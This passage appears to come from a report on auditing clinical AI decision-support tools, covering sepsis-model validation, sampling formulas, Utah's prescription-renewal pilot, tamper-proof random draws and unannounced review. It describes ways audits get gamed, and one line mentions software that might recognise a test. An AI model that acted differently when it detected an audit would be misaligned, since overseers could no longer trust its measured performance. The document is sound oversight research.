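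Rechecks can also be used in clinical audits. A second reviewer can open exactly the same patient file, whereas a factory's emissions can change in the days between audit and recheck. But the engineering colleges took fresh samples, while a second reviewer who reads the same file can be misled by any errors in it. If a doctor signed without looking at the image and the log wrongly shows that she opened it, both reviewers will pass the case. A recheck therefore needs some evidence that the first reviewer didn't use, such as a separate log from the image viewer.

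Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to transfer to clinical care. Two honest clinicians can disagree about whether a colleague's review was adequate, so a bonus for matching a second reviewer would reward auditors for guessing that reviewer's opinion. Such a bonus could work for factual items, such as whether the doctor opened the image before signing.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors and someone with the power to assign them. Gujarat had both. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked there, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. For clinical AI, a regulator, an insurer or the head office of a hospital chain could make the assignments. An auditor has to learn the hospital's record system, the software's settings and the local pathway before her judgements are very useful. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting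 to know a client is costly.

Follow-up is the weakest part of the audit process. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), Gujarat's manufacturers complained before the experiment that the audits were useless because the regulator had never acted on them. In 2010 the state's High Court kept the programme and ordered the regulator to follow up. Few hospitals face a penalty comparable to a power cut if their doctors skip a review. It is therefore more realistic to hope for more truthful reports than for better conduct, unless the hospital's board commits in advance to act on the reports.

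### The Epic Sepsis Model

In clinical AI, the nearest equivalent to a recheck is external validation, in which researchers test a developer's figures on other patients. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives a figure of 0.63, from a test on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis.

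Differences in method were enough to produce this gap, without anyone falsifying anything. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, since a warning at that point is of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

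Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold in a hypothetical set-up, and that hospitals tune the threshold before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The point about thresholds is fair for the number of alerts, but it doesn't explain the area under the curve of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

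Later evidence also showed that the first version performed poorly. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency*, examined 145,885 emergency visits in Houston during 2023. They found that the model's sensitivity was 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert and 41.5% over the whole hospital stay, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

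Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022, and its own figures for that version have held up better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from three sites. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

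Wong and colleagues were independent of Epic, but they followed its advice on which patients to exclude. Epic considers the scores unreliable in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. Counting those patients as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The researchers disclose the exclusion and warn hospitals about it, but a reader who sees only the headline figures would not know about it.

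The choice of what to count can matter even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, without tuning it to local patients. When they used each patient's highest score, the area under the curve was 0.86. When they evaluated each prediction during a stay separately, it was 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for every true one. This gap is bigger than the one between Epic and Michigan, even though the researchers, patients and software were the same. Even an independent auditor has to settle the definition, the exclusions and the unit of analysis before she sees the results.

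External validation also does not determine who will act on the findings. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used the first version. The findings had gone to journal readers, none of whom could make a hospital switch versions.

### Internal teams, outside assessors and developers

Mount Sinai Health System in New York has what it calls an independent AI assurance lab. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, this dedicated team tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and possible harm, makes recommendations to the AI governance team, and monitors the tools once they are in use. The lab can be independent of the staff who want a particular tool, but not of the health system it belongs to.

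| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who controls the data | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant admits the auditor, who takes samples | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | As before, plus unannounced rechecks | The plant and the regulator |
| Mount Sinai's lab | The health system | The health system | The health system | Its AI governance team |
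| A developer's own check | The developer | The developer | The developer and hospitals that share data | The developer |

The case for insiders is that they can quickly find out why something happened. At the Mayo Clinic, the weekly run count of a brain-imaging algorithm fell to zero. The team asked the scanner technologists and learned that someone had changed the label on the image series, so the system no longer sent the images to the algorithm. An outsider with the same chart would have seen the drop but might have needed weeks to learn whom to ask. Insiders can also check the algorithm every day, which a visiting auditor will not do.

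Auditing AI tools takes a lot of staff time. Mount Sinai has more than 100 AI uses in operation, and for each tool its lab examines, staff may have to map the workflow, design and run tests, and set up monitoring. Mount Sinai built about a third of the tools itself, so the lab sometimes judges its colleagues' work. The Mayo Clinic team described by Cook and colleagues monitors algorithms that it developed itself.

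Outside assessors have less to lose from an unwelcome finding, and they can compare hospitals. ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, said in November 2026 that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform after deployment. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that it is looking for hospitals to help develop the framework. The hospitals that volunteer may well be those that already check most carefully. Certification has the same problem, because hospitals apply for the Joint Commission's new AI certificate, as TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* explains.

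Outside auditors lack clinical context and access to data, which is the usual objection to using them, but both problems are easier to fix than a conflict of interest. A hospital can give an outside auditor read-only access to the log and a clinician to answer her questions, provided that she draws the cases herself and makes the final judgement. She loses much of her independence if she depends on the audited department for files.

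Independence also depends on what the auditor is judging. The sepsis researchers were outsiders to Epic but worked at or with the hospitals that ran its model, which gave them live scores and detailed patient records. Hospital staff are therefore well placed to audit a vendor's software. They are much less well placed to report that doctors they work with approve its output without checking it, so an outside auditor is most useful for that part of the audit.

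Developers have the strongest technical case. They can see inside the model, pool data from many hospitals and repair what they find; Epic built the first sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters. But they too can lack data. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, for example, negotiates contracts that bar vendors from using patient data for their own benefit unless the vendors show how that use would improve patients' care. Hospitals also struggle to compare developers' reports. Inova Health in Virginia, which has about 70 AI features in use, received performance reports from vendors, but each covered a single feature. A developer's check is a good way to find bugs but a poor defence against gaming by the developer, as when eClinicalWorks allegedly typed in the drug codes for its certification test.

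A hospital could combine these strengths by copying the rechecks from Gujarat. Its internal team would review cases throughout the year, and an outsider would recheck a random fifth of them, picking the cases only after the team had recorded its verdicts. Suppose the team passes 95% of cases and the outsider fails one in five of the passes she rechecks. If she is right, the true pass rate is about 76%. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on clinical AI. Duflo and colleagues followed their scheme for only two years and warn that rechecker and auditor might eventually collude. In Gujarat the rechecking colleges could not compete for the audits they checked, and a hospital could similarly bar the outsider from doing other paid work for the hospital.

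## Random selection of cases and the chance of finding a failure

Hospital files probably contain more failures than average if a patient complained, a doctor overrode the AI's advice or the software raised an alert. But an outside auditor who reads only these files can't find cases in which the AI missed something and nobody objected.

### Failures that nobody flags

In the invented case of the missed hip fracture, for example, the software raised no alert, the doctor did not override it, and there might have been no complaint either if the woman had gone to another hospital. An auditor would have found her file only by opening files that looked fine.

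Some published audit methods have this gap. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for UK hospital departments, includes two example audits of software that detects pneumothorax. In the simple one, the auditor checks every X-ray that the AI flagged. This gives the share of flags that are correct but can't reveal a pneumothorax that the AI missed. In the more thorough one, the auditor compares the AI's result with the radiologist's report and re-examines the X-rays on which they differ. If both the AI and the radiologist missed a pneumothorax, the case counts as a true negative. The college does recommend pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the ideal comparison, which would catch some of these shared misses.

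A study in Kenya gives an idea of how much an audit of flagged cases can miss. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model checks the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a rollout in which half of the clinicians saw the tool's output and the tool ran unseen for the other half. They drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and had 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool judge the records.

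The physicians found a clinically meaningful diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the tool's last rating of the diagnosis was red, and in 20.5% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68.1% and 33.6%. For the choice of tests, they were about the same (29.4% for red and 30.7% for green). These figures are rough, since two physicians who read the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

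An auditor who read only the red visits would therefore find diagnostic errors quickly but would miss most of them. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that roughly 300 of the rated visits ended red for diagnosis, 1,400 yellow and 1,200 green. By those estimates, about a sixth of the diagnostic errors were in red visits and more than a quarter were in green ones.

Penda's staff could also report safety concerns, and the reviewers of these reports found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. This is compatible with the physicians' findings. The reviewers also checked whether the tool had failed to prevent harm, but they saw only cases that someone had noticed and reported, whereas the physicians judged a random sample of visits.

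### How many cases an auditor needs

If an auditor picks cases at random, she can calculate her chance of finding a failure. Let p be the share of all cases that contain a failure, and let q be her sensitivity, the share of failures she recognises when she reads the file. The chance that a randomly chosen case contains a failure and that she spots it is p × q, or pq. The chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − pq. If she reads n cases, the chance that it doesn't happen in any of them is (1 − pq) multiplied by itself n times. Her chance of finding at least one failure is whatever remains:

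**1 − (1 − pq)^n**

If a fraction p of cases contain a failure and a reviewer catches each failure she reads with probability q, her chance of finding at least one in n randomly selected cases is 1 − (1 − pq)^n. To be 95% sure of finding one, she needs n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pq) cases, rounded up. If 1% of cases contain a failure and she never misses one, she needs 299 cases. If she catches only half of the failures she reads, she needs 598.

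| Share of cases with a failure | Cases needed, perfect reviewer | Cases needed, reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An auditor therefore needs to read only a few files to find a common failure, but many to find a rare one. If clinicians failed to review the advice properly in 300 of 1,000 cases and she draws 30 files at random instead of letting the hospital pick them, she can expect about nine failures, and her chance of seeing at least one is above 99.99%. For a failure that affects one patient in a thousand, she has to read about 3,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding a case, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes per file. Software that screens every case could shorten the search, but it would make errors of its own.

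The number of cases a hospital handled hardly affects how many an auditor needs to read, unless that number is small. If the failure rate is 1%, she needs to read about 300 cases whether the hospital handled 50,000 or 500,000. If it handled only 500, of which five contain a failure, she needs to read 225, because each case she reads without finding a failure noticeably raises the failure rate among the rest.

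The formula assumes that every case has the same chance of selection. Suppose a faulty update makes the software fail in half of all cases for one week and in none for the rest of the year, or about 1% of the year's cases. An auditor who draws 299 cases at random from the whole year has about a 95% chance of finding a failure. If she instead picks one week at random and reads all of its files, however many there are, her chance is 1 in 52. Reading one ward's files from a convenient month has the same weakness, even if nobody chose the month to make the hospital look good.

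Finding one failure is also much easier than measuring how common failures are. An auditor needs about 1,500 cases to estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point, and even more to compare two rates. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than clinicians without it, but even with thousands of rated visits, the confidence interval ran from 7% to 24%.

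The Royal College of Radiologists leaves the sample size to each department, and one of its examples shows why that is risky. The college suggests that a department might investigate if the AI and the radiologists disagree in 3% of pneumothorax cases at one audit and 8% at a later one. In samples of 100 cases, that is a rise from three disagreements to eight, which could easily be due to chance, but in samples of 1,000 it almost certainly would not be. A department that reads 100 files per audit will investigate some changes that are due to chance and miss some real deterioration.

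### When a sample contains no failures

If an auditor finds no failures in a random sample of n cases, failures may still occur, but the result puts an upper limit on how common they plausibly are. If the true failure rate is p and the auditor recognizes every failure she reads, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If she recognizes only half of the failures she reads, the limit doubles to about 2%.

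Penda's quality team first checked the safety of AI Consult in 2024, when clinicians still had to click a button to get the model's comments. The team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases and scored each comment from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One visit had too little documentation to assess. Of the other 99 comments, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, so the team found nothing unsafe.

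By the rule of three, finding no unsafe advice in 100 cases is compatible with a harmful comment in up to 3% of uses. Clinicians were using that version in about 60% of visits, and Penda handles around 1,000 visits a day, so the audit couldn't rule out as many as 18 harmful comments a day. The audit was still worth doing, because if a tenth of the comments had been harmful, a competent team would almost certainly have found some, and Penda could have stopped at that point. But a report that says "no unsafe advice in 100 cases" should also give the 3% figure, because most readers will otherwise assume the true rate is close to zero.

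### Sampling flagged and unflagged cases separately

In many uses, most AI results are negative, so a simple random sample contains few positive ones. An auditor who wants to learn about both can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each.

Suppose a hospital's software handled 50,000 X-rays last year and flagged 2,000 of them. An auditor reads 100 of the flagged X-rays and finds 4 errors, then reads 480 of the 48,000 unflagged ones and finds 2. The combined rate of 6 errors in 580 cases, or 1.03%, gives too much weight to the flagged X-rays, because she read one in 20 of them and only one in 100 of the others.

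To correct this, she scales each group back up to its real size:

- The flagged group has an error rate of 4%, which is 80 errors among 2,000 X-rays.
- The unflagged group has an error rate of about 0.42%, which is 200 errors among 48,000 X-rays.
- The total is 280 errors among 50,000 X-rays, or 0.56%.

Simple pooling nearly doubles the estimated error rate and misrepresents where the errors are. Two thirds of the errors in the sample came from flagged X-rays, but over 70% of the errors in the hospital are in unflagged ones.

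The reliability of the weighted figure is limited mainly by the error rate among unflagged X-rays, which is based on only 2 errors in 480 cases. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.05% to 1.5%, or roughly 25 to more than 700 silent errors a year. An auditor who mainly worries about silent errors should therefore spend most of her time on unflagged cases.

A simple random sample of 580 X-rays would have estimated the overall rate about as well. But it would have included only about 23 flagged X-rays, with perhaps one error among them, which is too few to learn much about false alarms. Stratifying is more useful when a small group of patients is at high risk. In the hip fracture audit by Liu and colleagues, the software was wrong on half of a group of abnormal hips, but a random sample of 100 images would contain at most about five of them. An auditor who suspects such a problem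 should draw extra cases from that group and then give them less weight in the overall estimate.

The auditor can treat complaints and overrides as a separate stratum and read all of them, since they are few and probably contain a high proportion of failures. Each then counts once, while a file from a one-in-100 sample counts 100 times.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has written a schedule of case reviews into a contract. Doctronic, a US company, has software that asks patients about their medication and decides whether to renew an existing prescription. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the review becomes lighter in three phases:

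- For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the software passed to a doctor.

Only the first phase is strictly decision support. After that, the software itself sends renewals to the pharmacy, so by the time a later review finds a mistake, the patient may already have the drug.

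The pilot went live in January 2026. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it, warning among other things that patients who get refills without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Complaints don't reveal this kind of failure, because the patient gets the drug she asked for. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in the first phase, with a physician reviewing every refill.

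TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports mixed results after five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and for the other 9% they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Without a physician's review, those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy, though they were not necessarily mistakes. The physicians judged from information the software had gathered, so they could miss anything it had not collected.

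The state has since tightened the rule for leaving the first phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medications now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. This in effect stratifies the cases by medication group. The permitted drugs range from vitamin D to blood thinners. If 5% of the first 250 patients had been taking blood thinners, the old rule could have released those drugs from prior review after about a dozen cases. By the rule of three, 12 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of over 20%, while 250 such cases lower the upper limit to 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the permitted list.

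The last phase is less likely to find failures than it looks, because the chance of finding one depends almost entirely on the number of cases reviewed, not the percentage. If the software handles 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 500 cases, and a perfect reviewer would have a 99% chance of catching a failure that affects 1% of patients. If it handles 200 a month, a 5% sample is 10 cases and the chance is under 10%. A rule such as "10% of renewals or 300, whichever is more" would fix this, and a small programme would then review every case.

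The office says that Doctronic's first term ends in October 2026 and that continuing it would require a new decision. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The state announced three more pilots that month (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). One renews prescriptions, one treats acne and one plans pelvic floor physiotherapy.

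For pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats patients, the office describes stricter rules. At first, two independent physicians have to approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after the software has agreed with the physicians in at least 95% of hundreds of cases and has not missed any condition that should have made it stop. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard. In the long run, reviewers have to sample at least 10% of cases each month, so the problem with sampling by percentage remains.

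### X-rays that AI calls normal

Random review matters most when no human looks at the case. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss letting software report chest X-rays on its own if it finds nothing wrong. UK law does not yet allow this, because a human has to sign off each report. If the law changed, hospitals would lose their usual check of comparing the AI's result with the radiologist's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays the AI had classified as normal. They think adverse event reports would probably not be enough, since staff rarely file them for medical devices.

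They don't give a sample size, but a hospital can calculate one from the formula once it has a rough idea of the failure rate. In the studies they cite, software set up for this purpose caught over 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones as normal. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year and half are abnormal. If the software catches 99% of the abnormal ones and clears half of the normal ones, it will call 2,550 X-rays normal and be wrong about 50 of them, a failure rate of about 2%, even though it misses only 1% of abnormal X-rays. A radiologist who catches every miss would need to re-read 152 of the 2,550 to have a 95% chance of finding one, and a radiologist who catches half of them would need to re-read 305. Both samples are small enough that the hospital would keep most of the time it had saved.

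But many of those 50 missed findings might be harmless, such as old scars. If the hospital cares mostly about missed cancers, and these make up one in a thousand of the "normal" X-rays, it would have to re-read most of the pile. Hospitals could avoid this by pooling their samples, if they use the same software version and agree on what counts as normal. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on what counts as normal, and until there is, two hospitals could report very different failure rates for the same software.

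A radiologist who knows that an X-ray comes from the "normal" pile may look less carefully, which lowers q. The hospital can avoid this by mixing the sampled X-rays into the ordinary worklist without a label. This would also help with a problem that worries Nash and colleagues, that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. They suggest randomly allocating some normal X-rays to radiologists.

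### Who draws the sample

These calculations fail if the audited party can influence which cases the auditor sees. A hospital can do this by hand-picking cases, or by drawing several random samples and submitting only the most favorable one.

Suppose 1% of cases contain a failure and the hospital has to submit 100 random files. A single sample has about a 37% chance of being clean, meaning it contains no failures. If the hospital's analyst draws five samples, the chance that at least one is clean is about 90%. The clean sample would not look suspicious, since it has the normal mix of wards, dates and patients. The analyst may not think of redrawing as cheating if he tells himself that the first sample had too many incomplete files.

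The Utah agreement doesn't guard against this. It sets the percentage of renewals that physicians review each month, but it doesn't specify who picks them or require that the choice be random. The company's monthly reports must contain excerpts from a "random sampling" of successful and unsuccessful cases, but the company compiles those reports itself. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* describes a network of third-party evaluators for the programme, and the state's office says that independent firms and academic organisations review the software's decision logs. If these evaluators receive the complete logs, they can choose the cases themselves.

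The simplest safeguard is for the outside auditor to draw the sample. But then the hospital has to trust her not to keep drawing until she finds something embarrassing. Both sides can avoid having to trust each other by making the draw repeatable:

1. The hospital lists every eligible case for the period and numbers them.
2. It calculates a hash of the list and gives this to the auditor. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry.
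3. Both sides wait for a number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a named national lottery draw.
4. A program that they agreed on beforehand uses this number to select the cases.

Anyone who has the list, the lottery result and the program can repeat the draw and get the same cases. The hospital can't redraw, because there is only one valid lottery result. It also can't quietly remove a bad case after the draw, because the list would no longer match the hash. It therefore doesn't matter much who runs the program. The method costs almost nothing, but the two sides have to agree on the program and the sample size before the lottery, or they could change those to influence which cases are selected.

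The procedure doesn't show that the list was complete. If a hospital left its night shifts off the list, the sample would still be verifiable but would cover only day shifts. The auditor can test for this by taking some cases from a source that the audited department doesn't control and checking that each is on the list. For X-rays, the source could be the scanner's record of examinations. In Utah, it could be the pharmacies, since the agreement requires that pharmacists be able to tell which renewals came from the AI.

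Leaving cases off a list can also be legitimate, but it still limits what the sample can show. Penda recorded 87,931 visits during its study. Fewer than half remained after Korom and colleagues excluded visit types in which clinicians rarely write notes, one clinic outside the study area, and patients who had not given consent. They disclose these exclusions, and their random sample fairly represents the remaining visits, but it can't show how the tool performs in the excluded ones. They also disclose that OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who judged the cases. Drawing cases at random doesn't remove that conflict of interest, because it determines only which cases those physicians read.

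The auditor also needs a rule for missing files. If the program selects 300 cases and the hospital can produce only 285 files, the 15 missing ones could be the worst. The auditor should not replace them with new cases, since the hospital could then remove bad cases from the sample by losing their files. Instead, she can report a range. If she finds 3 failures in the 285 files, the failure rate in her sample is between 1%, if none of the missing cases were failures, and 6%, if all of them were. The hospital can narrow this range by finding the missing files.

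## Unannounced review and its effect on behaviour

A repeatable random draw stops a hospital from choosing which cases the auditor sees, but it can't stop staff from taking extra care in a month when they expect an audit. The usual remedy is to give no warning. Studies of whether this works seem to contradict each other, partly because "no warning" can mean several things.

### Three ways to review without warning

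On an unannounced visit, auditors arrive on a day that staff could not have predicted. Once the auditors are there, staff know they are being watched and can change how they work, so surprise protects only evidence that already exists, such as last week's notes. *Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a literature review for the agency that sets Australia's hospital standards, distinguishes unannounced visits from short-notice visits, where the hospital knows the rough period and learns the exact date about two days ahead.

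In covert observation, staff don't know anyone is observing them, even while it happens. Hospitals have used this to measure hand washing, for example by having a medical student on a ward round secretly count how often the doctors clean their hands.

An auditor can review stored cases without a visit by selecting them after the care is over and reading the files. Such a review is unannounced if the doctor could not know, when signing the note, whether anyone would review that case. The auditor can give the hospital weeks of notice before reading the files, because nobody can change the care any more. Staff might still change the records, so the auditor needs a log that they can't edit.

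| Form of review | What staff don't know | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visit | The date, until the auditors arrive | Anything they do during the visit |
| Covert observation | That anyone is observing | Nothing, unless they spot the observer |
| Later review of stored cases | Which cases the auditor will read | The records, if they can edit them |

Reviewing cases afterwards suits AI decision support best, because the software already keeps a log. It also works on software that might recognise a test, since a real case contains no sign that someone will review it.

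### Why surprise should help

The argument for surprise rests on three premises:

1. Staff know what the auditor checks.
2. They can change it for a short time.
3. They gain by doing so.

If all three conditions hold, staff who know the audit date will improve for the audit and relapse afterwards, and withholding the date prevents this. If any condition fails, withholding the date adds little. For example, it can help an auditor check whether doctors open every image, because they could do so just for the audit week. It helps little in checking the accuracy of fracture software, which a hospital can't improve for just a week. If a hospital writes a missing approval document before an announced visit, it will still have the document afterwards, so the improvement is real.

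An Australian pilot that Hinchcliff and colleagues summarise fits this pattern. Twenty healthcare organisations and seven general practices had two days' notice of an assessment. Compared with earlier announced assessments, the assessors were more critical of clinical standards than of administrative ones. The pilot was small and had no randomised comparison group, so it is only weak evidence.

Unannounced review also can't prevent every kind of gaming. Scanlan (2026) notes in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* that hospitals may put their most compliant staff on duty during assessments, plan the timetable so that assessors miss weak areas, distract the assessors, and build friendly relations with them. Arranging the roster takes advance planning, but managers can still distract or befriend assessors who arrive without notice.

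### The Danish trial

The best test of unannounced hospital inspections comes from Denmark. The national accreditation institute had always announced its visits, and doctors complained that preparing for them took time away from patients. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that ran from August 2014 to March 2015. The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 agreed to take part. Twelve were randomly assigned to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones.

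The trial involved some deception. Every hospital received a date for a meeting at which the inspectors would report their findings, and the researchers let every hospital assume that the inspection would take place on the two days before the meeting. The inspectors came on those days in the announced group, but about three months earlier in the other group.

Nine trained inspectors carried out all the visits in pairs of one doctor and one nurse. They rated hospital departments on 113 indicators of organisation, continuity of care and patient safety, which produced 16,202 usable measurements. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of measurements on unannounced visits and 96.5% on announced ones. In the statistical analysis, compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower on unannounced visits (*P* = 0.54), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The difference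 could easily be due to chance. The same was true of six standards critical to patient safety. The researchers had expected unannounced visits to double the share of faults from 5% to 10%.

But the third premise barely held in this trial. The researchers and hospitals had agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect accreditation, so hospitals that knew when inspectors were coming had little reason to prepare. If neither group prepared, similar scores would be expected. Ehlers and colleagues raise this possibility. They could not confirm rumours that hospitals had deliberately done nothing, and they point out that politicians followed accreditation results closely, but they did not measure how much the hospitals prepared.

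The measurements also contained less information than their number suggests. Results from the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less. The researchers had assumed a correlation of 0.01 within hospitals, but it was 0.11. By a standard formula, m measurements with correlation r contain as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Hospitals averaged 704 measurements each, which is equivalent to about 88 independent measurements with the assumed correlation but only about 9 with the actual one.

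Even so, the confidence interval excludes the five-point difference that the researchers were looking for. Ehlers and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole hospitals, which reflects how much the hospitals differed. It is therefore probably a better guide than the formula, which would give a much wider interval of about five points either way. It is still approximate, since 22 of the 100 resampled analyses failed to produce a result.

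The interval does not rule out a smaller effect. Inspectors found faults in 3.5% of measurements on announced visits. At the edge of the interval, surprise would add 2.5 percentage points, which is about 70% more faults. The trial is therefore good evidence that surprise makes no large difference in hospitals that already do well and have nothing at stake, but weak evidence about hospitals that have something to lose.

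Staff in both groups could see the inspectors for two days. The trial could detect preparation before the visit, but not any change in behaviour that the inspectors' presence caused equally in both groups.

### Hand washing with and without a visible observer

Studies of hand washing measure the effect of an observer's presence. All three premises hold in these studies because staff know the rules, can follow them within seconds and avoid embarrassment by doing so.

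*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and covert observation at a large hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, over 15 months. The Hawthorne effect is the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is watching. The 38 open observers were mostly nurses, and the 93 covert observers were mostly medical students on their rotations. The students memorised short codes for what they saw and wrote them down after two or three observations. The researchers matched 3,047 openly observed occasions for hand washing with covertly observed ones by department, occupation, type of location and time of observation. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the openly observed occasions and 55% of the covertly observed ones.

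The size of the gap depended on who was being careful for the observer:

| Group | Openly observed | Covertly observed |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% |
| Intensive care units | 81% | 69% |
| Outpatient clinics | 65% | 24% |

Open observation therefore gave the wrong ranking as well as the wrong level of performance. Nurses appeared to do far better than physicians when observed openly, but they did slightly worse when observed covertly. A hospital that openly audits how its staff review AI advice could make the same mistake and train the wrong department.

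Some of the gap may come from the observers rather than the staff. Both groups of observers had nearly identical training and passed the same test, but the students could misremember, and the hospital paid them $0.30 per observation, which rewards quantity. The two groups also watched similar occasions, not the same ones.

Other hospitals show gaps of similar size. *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013) reports that compliance at another Taiwanese hospital was 44.1% according to covert medical students, 74.4% according to infection control nurses, and 94.1% according to a doctor and a nurse from each ward. The overall figures are hard to compare because the students watched mostly doctors and the infection control nurses watched mostly other nurses, but the students found lower compliance in every occupation. The infection control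 nurses and the ward staff both observed openly, so visibility can't easily explain the 20-point gap between their figures. Pan and colleagues suspect that the ward's own observers felt peer pressure, a conflict of interest that arises when hospital staff audit their colleagues.

*The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* (Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues, 2022) reports that compliance in an Israeli intensive care unit was about 42% when monitored by camera and 64% when an observer was openly present. The figures come from different periods, so the comparison is rough. Staff knew that someone might be watching through the cameras, but this general awareness apparently had much less effect than an observer in the room.

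Opening an X-ray before signing is like hand washing in that it is quick, staff know they should do it, and an observer can see whether it happens. The hand-washing studies are therefore a better guide than the Danish trial to how far an auditor standing beside the doctor might overestimate how often doctors review AI advice. A log can replace the covert student, but a doctor who knows about the log can open an image without studying it, and the log would still record the image as opened.

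### Inspection weeks in US hospitals

Once inspectors arrive for an unannounced visit, staff know they are being observed. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined whether death rates changed during such visits. The Joint Commission, the main US accreditation body, has inspected hospitals unannounced since 2006. The researchers used data from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 on patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and after.

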